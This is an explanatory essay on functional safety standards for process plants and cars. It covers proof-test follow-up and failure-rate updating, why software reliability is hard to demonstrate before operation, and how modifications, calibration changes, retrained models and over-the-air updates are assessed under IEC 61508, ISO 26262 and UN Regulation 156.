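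Even a team that has followed every HR entry relies on the convention described earlier, because nobody has measured its program's failure probability.

### Five stages of assessment

IEC 61511 adds independent reviews, called functional safety assessments, at five stages. Stages 1 and 2 examine the design before installation begins. Lundteigen describes them as optional but often advisable, because a serious design error costs more to correct later. Stage 3 is mandatory and takes place before start-up, as the last check before people rely on the system. Stage 4 is also mandatory and recurs throughout the plant's life, for example every five years. Stage 5 reviews preparations for dismantling the system.

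The assessors often come from an outside company. They spot-check the main documents, such as the hazard analysis and the safety requirements, and interview the staff. One or two people typically prepare for a few days and spend a day or two at the plant. They might use a checklist to find out whether the designers calculated the response time for each hazardous event, and whether technicians can test every safety function completely.

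ISO 26262 has no equivalent of the recurring review in stage 4. A review every five years still relies on what the plant has recorded since the last one.

### Follow-up between assessments

IEC 61511 covers operation and maintenance (IEC, 2016). In practice, plant staff have to record and classify failures, test the safety functions periodically, recalculate the PFD from observed failure rates, and act if the result no longer meets the SIL.

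Neither standard prescribes a detailed method for this, but Norwegian oil companies have one from the research institute SINTEF and Lundteigen's university, NTNU. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008) set out the procedure and its formulas in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*. IEC 61511 uses the term "safety instrumented system" for a protection system like the vessel's. Solfrid Håbrekke of SINTEF joined Hauge and Lundteigen for later editions, the latest of which is the *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023).

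Under the 2008 procedure, a technician who finds a failed valve records how it failed and how the failure was discovered. A valve that failed to close during a test had a dangerous undetected failure. If an alarm had reported the same fault earlier, the failure would count as detected and would not enter λ_DU. The procedure also controls bypasses, which let staff disable a safety function during maintenance or start-up. The function cannot respond while a bypass is active, so staff must log the bypass, arrange other protection and tell the next shift.

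The procedure also gives the plant a yearly check. If *n* similar devices each run for a time *t*, the expected number of dangerous undetected failures is *n* × *t* × λ_DU. For 500 smoke detectors with a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, that is about four a year. If technicians find more failures than expected, the plant has to look for the cause and consider testing more often. If they find fewer, it may be able to test less often.

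### A worked example

Suppose the vessel's shutdown valve has a dangerous undetected failure rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and technicians test it once a year, so the test interval τ is 8,760 hours. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the valve is the only part of the shutdown function that can fail.

Just after a successful test, the valve almost certainly works. The probability that it has seized since then grows roughly as λ*t*, and reaches λτ just before the next test. A demand can come at any time in the year, so what matters is the average:

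PFD ≈ λτ/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³.

The valve fails on about one demand in 228. This is better than the required one in 200 and within SIL 2.

The owner has 100 of these valves on similar vessels. In three years they accumulate 2.63 million hours, and at the design rate technicians should find two or three of them seized. They find 13. The observed rate is 13 divided by 2.63 million, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, five times the design figure. The PFD is now

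5 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻²,

or one failure in 46 demands, which is only SIL 1. With a demand every two years, the pressure at each vessel would get past its protection system about once in 91 years, against the once in 400 that the owner accepted.

The owner can respond by testing more often:

| Test interval | PFD at 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | Within SIL 2? | Meets one in 200? |
|---|---|---|---|
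| 12 months | 2.2 × 10⁻² | No | No |
| 6 months | 1.1 × 10⁻² | No | No |
| 3 months | 5.5 × 10⁻³ | Yes | No |
| 2 months | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | Yes | Yes |

Frequent testing shortens the time a seized valve goes unnoticed, but Lundteigen points out that it does not make the valve more reliable. Testing 100 valves six times a year would be a lot of work, especially if each test interrupts production, so the owner may prefer to replace the valves with a better model.

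The formula also assumes that a test reveals every dangerous failure and leaves the valve as good as new. Hauge and Lundteigen consider both conditions hard to meet. Nobody can test the vessel's protection with a real runaway, and a technician can introduce a new fault by calibrating a sensor wrongly or forgetting to reopen a line. If the yearly test misses a tenth of the failures and they stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years, the original PFD almost doubles to 8.3 × 10⁻³. Bypassing the function for 38 hours a year, with no other protection in place, would also double the original figure.

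### How field data change the failure rate

Designers often take their first failure rates from handbooks. SINTEF publishes one with recommended values based on field feedback, including values for how many failures a test can be expected to find. These figures are averages over many sites. They do not necessarily reflect conditions at a particular plant, as *An Approach to Update the Failure Rates of Safety Barriers* points out in a study of a vessel at an ammonia plant.

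A plant's own data are more relevant but often scarce. Hauge and Lundteigen recommend recalculating the rates about every third year. By their rule, a plant can rely on its own data alone if the number of failures multiplied by the total hours in service exceeds about 3 million. The 100 shutdown valves had 13 failures in 2.63 million hours, which gives 34 million.

Their own example does not pass. A plant has 35 blowdown valves, which release gas in an emergency, with a design rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. In three years the valves accumulate 920,000 hours and one dangerous undetected failure. The field data alone give a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, but with one failure more or less the answer would be very different. The guideline therefore combines the field data with the design rate:

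updated rate = (γ + *x*) / (α + *T*),

where *x* is the number of failures and *T* is the total time in service. The values of α and γ express how much confidence the engineers have in the design rate. In this example they work out at 345,000 hours and 1, so the design rate counts as if it were one failure in 345,000 hours of earlier service. The updated rate is (1 + 1) / (345,000 + 920,000), or 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. As the plant collects more hours, its own experience gradually outweighs the design estimate.

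Under the guideline, the plant may double the test interval only if the observed rate is less than half the design rate and the whole 90% confidence interval lies below the design rate. It must halve the test interval if the observed rate is more than twice the design rate and the whole confidence interval lies above the design rate. The blowdown valves' observed rate is less than half the design rate, but the confidence interval extends above the design rate, to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶, so their test interval stays the same. The confidence interval for the 100 shutdown valves runs from about 2.9 to 7.9 × 10⁻⁶, above the design rate of 10⁻⁶, so the plant must test them twice as often.

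Testing twice as often is still not enough for SIL 2, as the table above shows. A later paper from the same institutions, *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* (2020), adds a second method that would reveal the shortfall by comparing the observed PFD directly with the required PFD.

*Industry 4.0 for the Process Industry* (2023) describes collecting failure data and recalculating as manual, "work-intensive tasks", and proposes a common data model so that software can do more of the analysis. In *APOS 2.0*, Lundteigen and Håbrekke (2026) presented a project to develop formats that let plants share failure data and help update the handbook. The failure rates used to design new plants would then draw on test results from existing ones.

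### Where follow-up stops

The phrase "design-time assurance" doesn't cover the industrial standards' requirements for operation. After ten years of tests, the evidence that the vessel's valve will close may come mostly from the plant's own records. If reliability falls, staff make a new calculation and decide what to do.

The method works only while the equipment stays the same. Pooling the hours of 100 valves over three years makes sense if they all have roughly the same failure rate throughout. Hauge and Lundteigen ask plants to accumulate data from every year of service, but after a redesign only the hours that apply to the new equipment count.

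The evidence for the program in the vessel's computer is not renewed in the same way. Hauge and Lundteigen note that a plant has few safety computers and that they seldom fail, so it may see no failure in its lifetime, and recalculating the failure rate may be neither feasible nor desirable. Even a better estimate would describe only the hardware. Suppose the program has the fault described earlier and discards any sudden jump in pressure as electrical noise. A technician who tests the system each year by raising the pressure signal slowly will see the valve close every time. Ten successful tests strengthen the evidence for the valve, but they do not reveal the fault, and the evidence for the software is still what the developers produced before start-up.

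Plants collect some information about how the whole function behaves. Lundteigen describes systems that log each activation and how long the valve took to close. Under the 2008 guideline, staff also compare the designers' assumptions with actual operating conditions and review how well working procedures prevent systematic failures. Any of these checks might expose a software fault, which the plant would then correct. Hauge and Lundteigen always treat such a correction as a modification, so the development requirements for modifications apply. The standards have no equivalent of the periodic PFD calculation to show whether a program's decisions are still good enough.

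The same approach would renew only part of the evidence for the distance-keeping controller. A carmaker with a million cars on the road could re-estimate how often the radar fails, if all the cars had the same radar. It could not pool their operating hours to assess the braking model, because each car adjusts its own model to the roads it drives on. Two cars that left the factory with identical software may be using different estimates of the available grip an hour later, and either may change its estimate again at the next patch of wet road.

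## Why the standards judge safety before operation

Each time a technician tests a valve, the plant gains new evidence that the valve works, but almost all the evidence for the program that controls it dates from before start-up. The reasons go back to the 1980s, when programmable controllers came into industrial use and many engineers did not want them used for safety functions.

Besides the worries about hidden faults and easy changes, Lundteigen recalls that software engineering was immature and had no agreed best practice for safety-critical programs. Some machinery standards of the time prohibited microcontrollers in safety functions. The new controllers won acceptance because they could do things that relays could not, such as reporting their own faults, timing the response of a safety function and handling plants too large for hardwired logic. IEC 61508 allowed them, but addressed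 the sceptics' concerns by requiring developers to look for faults early, follow agreed methods, control every change and keep records that an outsider could check.

The standards do not present their reasoning as a single argument, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Software faults are present from the start, so engineers should find them before anyone is exposed to them.
2. The required failure rates are too low to demonstrate by running the system.
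3. Engineers can specify the intended behaviour and the conditions of use in advance.
4. The system that the assessors examined is the system that people operate.
5. Assessment needs independent people, documents and time.

The conclusion is that a company should assess the system once, release it and keep its design fixed, but some of the premises are much stronger than others.

### Faults present from the first day

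Running a program does not change whether it meets its specification. Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's failures look random only because its surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable order. Sooner or later, a faulty program receives an input it handles wrongly. Every copy has the same fault, so a carmaker that releases a million faulty cars exposes a million drivers, which is a good reason to look for faults before release.

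It is less certain how much the search will find. Ladkin gives a typical rate of one error per 1,000 lines of safety-critical code, and one per 25,000 lines for a company that used formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking programs). A distance-keeping controller with 50,000 lines would go into service with about 50 errors at the first rate and two at the second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that testing first reveals the faults that cause frequent failures, leaving rarer ones that are harder to find. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. They also describe tests of a command and control system in which total testing time increased nearly twelvefold but the estimated mean time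 to failure increased by a factor of 3.7. In some large systems, reliability eventually levels off because the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

The premise therefore supports searching before release, but not the assumption that the search was complete.

### Failure rates too low to demonstrate

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate λ. The probability that it runs for a time *T* without failing is e^(−λ*T*). If a test is long enough, a system that bad would almost certainly have failed during it, so a test without failures is good evidence that the true rate is lower. Let α be the small probability that a system with rate λ gets through the test by luck. Setting e^(−λ*T*) = α gives

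*T* = −ln(α)/λ.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the test must last 3/λ hours. For 99% confidence, it must last 4.6/λ hours. These are the best cases, because they assume no failures occur. If one does, 95% confidence takes about 4.7/λ hours.

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists the hours of testing for each SIL when a function runs continuously. The table converts these hours into years of testing day and night.

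| SIL | Failure rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | With one unit | With 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 4 months |
| 2 | Below 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| 3 | Below 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 4 | Below 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years | 340 years |

The hardware limit for the distance-keeping controller at ASIL C is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. To show that its software also met this rate, the maker would have to drive 100 test cars around the clock for 34 years. If a fault appeared in the thirtieth year and engineers corrected it, the count would start again for the new version.

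Some engineers hoped to shorten the test by extrapolation. A reliability growth model uses the record of failures and repairs so far to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this with an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed six bugs. Their target was typical of aviation, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, for a program that handles ten inputs a second. According to the model, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it, and waiting for the last one to cause a failure would take 340,000 years.

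Prior knowledge helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer knows only that a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in a thousand of surviving another million. For an observer to conclude after a 1,000-hour test that the program has an even chance of surviving another million hours, they must have believed it more or less from the start. Ladkin asks why anyone with good reasons for that belief would bother with the test.

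The premise is much weaker for functions that rarely have to act. The vessel's shutdown may fail on at most one demand in 200, so by the same formula about 600 successful demands would give 95% confidence. Collecting them would take 1,200 years in the plant, where a demand occurs every two years, but only 25 days on a test rig that simulates one runaway reaction an hour.

However, the simulated runaways must resemble real ones, or a program that discards sudden jumps as noise could pass all 600 tests. Ladkin applies this condition very strictly. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which the safety function does not work properly. Even if an operating record lacks only this combination, it is no guide to a plant where the combination sometimes occurs. The testers must also notice every failure. Littlewood and Strigini returned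 to the subject in 2011 in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, where they accept that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests possible. That still leaves doubt about the simulator and the method of deciding whether each answer was right.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, although Part 7 acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in some useful cases but not in all, so a standard is unlikely to make this an objective. A company that does only what its standard requires may then miss a chance to reduce risk.

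The calculation also does not rule out collecting the hours after release. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would accumulate 3 × 10⁸ hours in nine months, but customers would bear the risk in the meantime.

### Proven-in-use arguments

Both standards let a developer use such a record for a component with a long history. ISO 26262 calls this the proven-in-use argument, which Schildbach describes as an exceptional way to bypass the whole development process. The component might be a control unit from an earlier car model or a product from another industry. For ASIL D, its observed incident rate must be below 1 FIT (10⁻⁹ per hour), a tenth of the rate the standard permits for safety-goal violations caused by random hardware faults. By the formula above, demonstrating this with 95% confidence requires 3 billion hours without an incident, and 70% confidence requires 1.2 billion.

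Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, give 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours for SIL 4, the same figure as Ladkin. This is a tenth of the ASIL D figure at the same confidence because the target rate is ten times higher. For SIL 1 they give 3 × 10⁶ hours, ten times Ladkin's figure, because theirs corresponds to the strict end of the SIL 1 band, 10⁻⁶ per hour, and his to the lenient end. In their experience even these amounts are hard to accumulate, so an assessor usually has to analyse the design anyway.

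A system can also run for a long time without failing and still be unsafe. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) reconstructs the case of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses. On 2 June 1985, the day before the first known accident, the eleven machines in service had together run for perhaps 50,000 hours without a failure. A proven-in-use claim for SIL 1 would have needed 300,000 hours.

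*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that a record of past operation counts only if the program's binary code and the microprocessor are identical to those that produced it, and that under IEC 61508 the record should cover a year or more of use. A team that retrains a learned component every month would never have a long enough record for the current version.

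### Does good practice predict a failure rate?

The second premise is as much a problem for design-time assurance as for runtime evidence. If running a system cannot demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour before release, a few months of laboratory testing cannot either. IEC 61508 avoids this problem with the convention described earlier, which lets a developer who has used the prescribed techniques claim the target rate.

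The main objection is that hardly anyone has measured whether the techniques produce that rate. Ladkin writes that nobody has ever shown a link between a specific technique and a level of software quality, let alone for a whole table of techniques and all four SILs. Even if a link existed, he sees no reason why the boundaries should fall at powers of ten. Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing in 2011 that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what a developer could claim after following the practices for a given SIL. Adler and Klaes (2022) note in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that nobody can show that a new set of measures for machine learning is as effective as the measures for ordinary software, because the standards never state how effective those have to be.

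A good track record adds only a little confidence that a company's next program will meet its target. Suppose the company's methods have produced ten programs and all ten met their targets. For an observer with no other knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected probability of another success after *n* successes in a row at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 11/12 after ten. That leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next program misses its target, and most companies could not prove that their first ten programs met theirs.

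Defenders of the method reply that there is nothing better. DO-178B, civil aviation's software guidelines, took this position and set no numerical targets for software errors, on the grounds that the available ways of estimating them could not be trusted. Some engineers think that assigning any probability to design faults wastes effort and encourages self-deception, though many of them also want better practices.

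Littlewood and Strigini, although critics, offer a more interesting defence. Reviews, proofs and coding rules are meant to leave no faults, so they are evidence for the probability that a program will never fail, which Littlewood and Strigini call the probability of perfection. If assessors were justifiably 99% confident that the vessel's program had no dangerous fault, the probability that such a fault ever caused a failure would be at most 1%, whether the plant ran for one year or thirty. This bound is useful, but it is not a failure rate, and somebody still has to justify the 99% confidence.

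The defence is a good reason to require careful development, and Ladkin's figures for formal methods suggest that some techniques reduce errors considerably. But the defence does not support the particular failure rate attached to each SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, think that developers should routinely demonstrate the reliability their software needs, and know of very few who have done so to an assessor's satisfaction. Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of extremely low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not let a plant's designers assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so the designers had to get any further risk reduction from separate equipment.

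### Specifying behaviour and conditions in advance

Assessors can only check a system against a description of what it should do and where. This works well for the gas vessel because its safety function has one relevant input, one limit and one action, and because the plant's owner controls most of the surroundings.

The description of even a simple system grows as its design develops. Ladkin's example is a level crossing, where a road crosses a railway. At the start, analysts can foresee that a barrier might stay up as a train approaches. They cannot ask what happens if the cable between the train sensor and the computer breaks until designers have put the two in separate places. Programmers later add more hazards by writing ambiguous code. The lifecycle diagram in IEC 61508 shows a single phase for hazard analysis, although the text requires another analysis if later decisions change the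 basis of the first.

A system can also contribute to an accident while meeting its specification. Ladkin describes an Airbus A320 that crashed at Warsaw in September 1993 after a fast landing in heavy surface water. The ground spoilers, which press the aircraft onto its wheels, and the reverse thrust did not work for nine seconds after touchdown, and the wheel brakes did not work for thirteen. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The control logic was designed to keep the spoilers and reverse thrust off in flight, and relied partly on sensing weight on the wheels. Its designers had not allowed for a landing in which the aircraft was on the ground but the logic did not yet detect that it had landed.

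Adler and Klaes expect more such cases as safety functions become more responsive to their surroundings. A mobile robot that stops whenever something is near requires few assumptions about the world, but one that steers around people has to predict where they will go, so its designers have to make assumptions about speed, visibility and the kinds of object it will meet. If it works in an open yard, for example, they may not have thought of cyclists. The premise was therefore already doubtful for cars and robots whose software never changes, which is largely why ISO 21448 exists.

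### Keeping the assessed system and the operated system the same

Evidence about one program is of little use in judging a slightly different one, because small changes to software can have large effects. Ladkin repeats a story in which the Linux kernel was designed to leave part of its memory uncleared at start-up, to supply a starting value for random numbers. Somebody noticed the uncleared memory and added code to clear it. The random numbers then stopped working properly, as did some important functions that needed them.

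Companies therefore identify every version and control every change. BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes* lists configuration management and change management among the requirements of ISO 26262 Part 8. These controls can keep the code in the car the same, but other things can still change.

Hardware changes as it ages. In May 1991 a Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand after reverse thrust deployed on one engine in flight. A mechanical interlock should have made this impossible. Ladkin reports that investigators later found, in tests, that the interlock's rubber seals became brittle over the years and could shed particles that jammed a valve. The interlock on an old aircraft therefore differed slightly from the one its designers had assessed. The industrial standards deal with ageing through the periodic tests described above.

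The surroundings change as well. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. So the fourth premise has always been an approximation, which the standards keep close enough to the truth by freezing the software, testing the hardware and restricting the conditions of use.

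### Independent people, documents and time

Developers can overlook flaws in their own designs. In a case that Ladkin describes, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The program did not need location data, and the developer had deliberately avoided relying on the signals. The assessors switched on a signal jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

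Nobody on the development team would have had much reason to try this. The assessors needed documents to learn what the developer believed, and time to test that belief. It was also much better to find this out before anyone relied on the program.

Judging safety before operation does not imply that one assessment is enough. Under IEC 61511, assessors already return to a plant every few years. Littlewood and Strigini warn that schemes that check only for compliance give companies little incentive to learn whether their methods work.

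### A controller that changes itself

The distance-keeping controller breaks the fourth premise even though its program is still identical to the assessed version a year after release. Change management therefore has nothing to record. However, the controller's braking model may by then differ from any that the test drivers experienced, in which case the car begins to brake at a different point. How much of the original evidence still applies depends on what has changed.

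It also breaks the third premise, at least in its usual form. Engineers can specify how the controller updates its estimate of grip and what range of values it may use, but they cannot list in advance every estimate that a million cars will reach on every road, or check how each car will brake with it. Braband and Schäbe read IEC 61508 as requiring a predictable system, and they suggest that statistical predictability could be enough for artificial intelligence. A system could then make occasional errors if their rate were known and fitted within the permitted rate of dangerous failures. But the system must learn from data that represent the conditions it will meet, and engineers cannot choose the data for a controller that learns on the road as they can for training in a laboratory.

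The other three premises still hold. The faults in the original program are present from the start, and adaptation may cause the car to run code that tests rarely reached. For example, if the controller divides by its grip estimate, a value near zero on ice could produce an absurdly long braking distance.

Low failure rates are even harder to demonstrate for a system that changes while operating. The formula for *T* assumes that λ is constant, and Butler and Finelli point out that if the failure probability changes, testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in time. Ladkin and Littlewood add that a program's response should depend only on its current input and not on anything it has stored. They allow an exception for programs that regularly return to a known starting state, because everything between two resets can count as one long input. A controller that cleared its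 braking model whenever the driver started the car might qualify, but not one that kept the model from one journey to the next. Each journey would then count as a single input, although hardly any two journeys would be the same.

Independent assessors would still need documents and time to judge a new braking model, but the controller can adopt one in less than a second, even while the vehicle is approaching queued traffic on a wet bend.

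## How the standards treat a changed system

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both require anyone who changes a released system to review the change before it takes effect, and their procedures are very similar.

### What counts as a modification

IEC 61508 uses "modification" for changes that people make to a finished system. Part 1 covers the "modification and retrofit" of systems in operation, and Part 3 covers corrections, enhancements and adaptations to validated software. "Adaptation" there means work by programmers, such as moving the program to a new processor, rather than a change that the program makes to itself.

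ISO 26262 distinguishes a "change", which alters an item during its own life, from a "modification", which creates a new item from an existing one, as when a maker builds next year's distance-keeping controller from this year's. A carmaker that updates cars already on the road is therefore making a change, and it follows the change-management clause in Part 8. The difference matters little in practice because both routes lead to an impact analysis.

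A change counts regardless of its size, because even one new number in a table of settings can alter when a car starts to brake.

### From change request to updated record

Suppose the owner of the gas vessel wants to raise the shutdown limit from 10 to 11 bar because harmless fluctuations keep closing the valve. Under IEC 61508, work can begin only after an authorised request that states the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. ISO 26262 also requires the request to identify the exact configuration it applies to, so that the analysis covers the same version that is changed.

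The next step is an impact analysis, which establishes what the change could affect and how much of the earlier work is still valid. In the vessel's program, only one number changes. But if the pressure in a runaway reaction rises by half a bar per second and the valve takes six seconds to close, the change raises the peak pressure from 13 to 14 bar, and a vessel designed for 13.5 bar would no longer be safe. Testing the program would not reveal this, because the program does what the new requirement specifies.

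The team then returns to the earliest lifecycle phase that the change affects and repeats the later phases. For the new pressure limit, this means returning to the hazard analysis. A coding error that left the requirements intact might require returning only to the code.

IEC 61508-3 grades the repeated checks by SIL, as it does for new software. It highly recommends (HR) rechecking the changed module at every SIL. It recommends (R) rechecking the other modules that the change affects at SIL 1, and highly recommends it at higher SILs. The team can then validate the complete system again or run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to show that what worked before still works.

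Both standards also require approval for a change. Under IEC 61508, permission to make a change depends on the results of the impact analysis. Under ISO 26262, authorised people such as the project manager and the safety manager accept, reject or postpone each change request. If the change affects safety, the company must update the confirmation reviews and the functional safety assessment before releasing the new version.

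Finally, the team updates the configuration record, which lists the versions of hardware, software, settings and documents that belong together. An engineer investigating an accident ten years later should be able to rebuild the version that was running when the accident happened.

The drafts of the next editions keep this outline. The IEC draft still gives software modification its own clause, and the requirements apply to whichever organisation makes the change, even if another company wrote the software. The draft of Part 8 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026) exempts systems that manufacturers have already released, but a manufacturer that alters one follows a safety lifecycle tailored to the alteration.

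### Hard cases

Engineers often change a number the software uses without changing the program itself. ISO 26262 Part 6 calls such numbers calibration data and requires engineers to specify their purpose, units, valid range and dependence on other data. For example, a braking model might assume at the start of a wet journey that the car can decelerate at 5 m/s². If engineers have verified the program for every value from 3 to 8 m/s² and the maker later wants to raise the assumed value to 6 m/s², they can show that the new value lies within the verified range instead of verifying the program again.

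Changing the value in cars already sold is still a modification, which requires a request, an impact analysis and a record. The earlier verification shows that the program calculates correctly with the new value, but not whether the value suits the road. At 120 km/h, the controller would allow 93 metres for stopping instead of 111. If the road permits a deceleration of only 5 m/s², braking starts about 18.5 metres late. The car's margin is only about 17 metres, so it would hit a stationary queue at roughly 15 km/h. The maker therefore has to repeat the wet-road braking tests, even though both values lie in the verified range.

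The draft of IEC 61508-3 has an annex on systems that engineers configure with data. The annex arranges its advice by how much the data can alter the system, from choosing settings for fixed functions to programming open-ended ones.

Replacing a sensor may or may not count as a modification. A mechanic who fits an identical radar after a collision is making a repair, and only has to follow the repair instructions and realign it. IEC 61511 likewise exempts "replacement in kind" from its change-management rules. Deciding what counts as identical is the difficult part. Many pressure sensors signal pressure as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If the vessel's sensor covers 0 to 16 bar, the 10-bar limit corresponds to 14 milliamps. On a similar-looking sensor that covers 0 to 25 bar, 14 milliamps corresponds to 15.6 bar, so the feed would stay open far beyond the limit. Fitting that sensor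 is a modification, so the team would have to correct the conversion in the program and test the whole shutdown function again.

A security patch is a modification even if it isn't meant to affect a safety function. Suppose the distance-keeping controller runs on an operating system from outside the car industry, and a patch fixes a vulnerability in the network code. If partitions separate that code from the braking functions, the impact analysis may justify keeping most of the braking evidence. The team would still have to test that the partitions work and that the controller sends a braking request every 20 milliseconds. They would also have to work quickly, because attackers can exploit the vulnerability until the patch is installed.

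ISO's draft specification *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2023) gives some guidance to makers who reuse such software. They classify the software by how uncertain its development was and how complex it is, and they keep the supporting evidence in the safety case up to date. Independent reviewers can check the classification and impact analysis for mistakes. A company can also set a complexity limit above which it advises its engineers not to use the software.

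Sending a new software version to a million cars is the same kind of modification, but the cars differ. A fleet with three radar models, two brake units and four earlier software versions has 24 combinations. The maker has to test the update on each one or justify ignoring some of the differences.

A retrained perception model is the hardest case. Its code may stay the same, but the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine what it recognises, so replacing them is a modification. An ordinary impact analysis traces which modules depend on the one that changed. Retraining can alter every weight, in which case the team cannot treat any part of the network as unaffected.

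A better average score can hide new errors. Suppose the old model missed 100 vehicles in a test of 10,000 and the new one misses 80. If the old model detected 30 of those 80, the maker has corrected 50 errors and introduced 30 new ones, perhaps all involving motorcycles. The team has to test the whole model again, along with the vehicle functions that use it. Much of this work falls under ISO 21448. For industrial systems, IEC's draft scope extends Part 3 of IEC 61508 to several classes of AI software, so the modification clause in Part 3 would apply to them.

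### Vehicle law and software updates

A carmaker that has followed ISO 26262 may still need official permission for an update. In countries that apply the UN vehicle regulations, an authority grants type approval to a vehicle model before the maker can sell it. An update can make cars that already belong to customers differ from the approved type. (Factory machines in the European Union have a separate legal test, under the EU Machinery Regulation.)

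*UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, "including a change of the configuration parameters". Its definition of software covers data as well as instructions. A recalibrated parameter or a retrained model therefore counts as a software update if the manufacturer distributes it in such a package.

The maker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its organisation and procedures for updates. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority may check compliance at any time. For every update, the maker must identify the affected systems and compare the update with the last known hardware and software of the target cars. The maker must also consider whether existing test results still cover the updated vehicle. If an installation fails, the car must be able to return to the previous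 version or enter a safe state. If one installation in 1,000 failed, 1,000 cars in a fleet of a million would need this fallback.

Whether the maker needs a new decision from the authority depends on what the update affects. Suppose the distance-keeping controller shares its radar software with automatic emergency braking, which UN Regulation 152 covers. If an update to that software changes the approved braking performance, the maker has to notify the authority. The authority may conclude that the car still complies, or it may require a further test report before it extends the approval. An update to the music player would normally need no new decision. The maker assesses each update first, so a mistake in its impact analysis could mean that the authority isn't notified of a relevant one.

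A software identification number, or RXSWIN, shows which approval the software belongs to. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so emergency braking software would have an R152SWIN. Under Regulation 156, the maker must change this number when a software change leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval, but not for every new version, so two cars with the same R152SWIN can run different programs. The maker keeps a register that links each number to the exact software versions and to their checksums, which are short codes calculated from the software and used to detect changes in it.

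The European Union is phasing in these requirements, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. They have applied to all new vehicle types since July 2024. Since July 2026 they have also applied to new complete vehicles if the maker sends out updates after registration that affect approved characteristics. Vehicles that several companies build in stages will follow in July 2029.

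The latest amendments to UN Regulation No. 156 became binding on 4 June 2026, according to a UN notice, *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, reports that the original version let makers decide whether to use RXSWINs, but the "01 series" of amendments makes them mandatory. Not all of the individual regulations for brakes, steering and driver assistance refer to RXSWINs yet. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a draft that would add the references. The draft would also let makers obtain separate approvals for registered and new cars, and keep extending an approval for updates after production has ended. The responsible UN working party discussed the draft in September 2026 but did not adopt it. That month Japan submitted *Questions concerning RxSWIN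 procedures*, asking among other things whether makers can carry out approval-relevant updates at all under regulations that lack the reference.

Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, pointed out that updates to cars already on the road involve national registration law as well as type approval, and called for countries to harmonise their rules. Five years later, the UN expert group on software updates still had updates after registration on its work programme, which runs until November 2029. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group may propose a new numbering system for approvals or a classification of updates. Its members disagree about whether the authority that approves a vehicle must be the one that certified the maker's update system.

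Makers can use ISO 24089, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* (2023, amended July 2024), for the engineering work behind an update. The Vehicle Certification Agency describes it as the closest standard to Regulation 156. It covers the organisation, the servers and vehicles, the update package and the campaign that distributes it, but excludes the development of the vehicle functions themselves. A maker could therefore follow ISO 24089 correctly and still distribute a badly designed braking program, so it also needs ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to judge the program.

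### Running the procedure faster

Much of the delay in this procedure comes from work that computers could do. When an engineer changes a line of code, software can trace which requirements depend on it, repeat the tests and draft the impact analysis. If a carmaker keeps 20,000 recorded traffic situations of 30 seconds each, replaying them in real time takes a week on one computer and ten minutes on a thousand.

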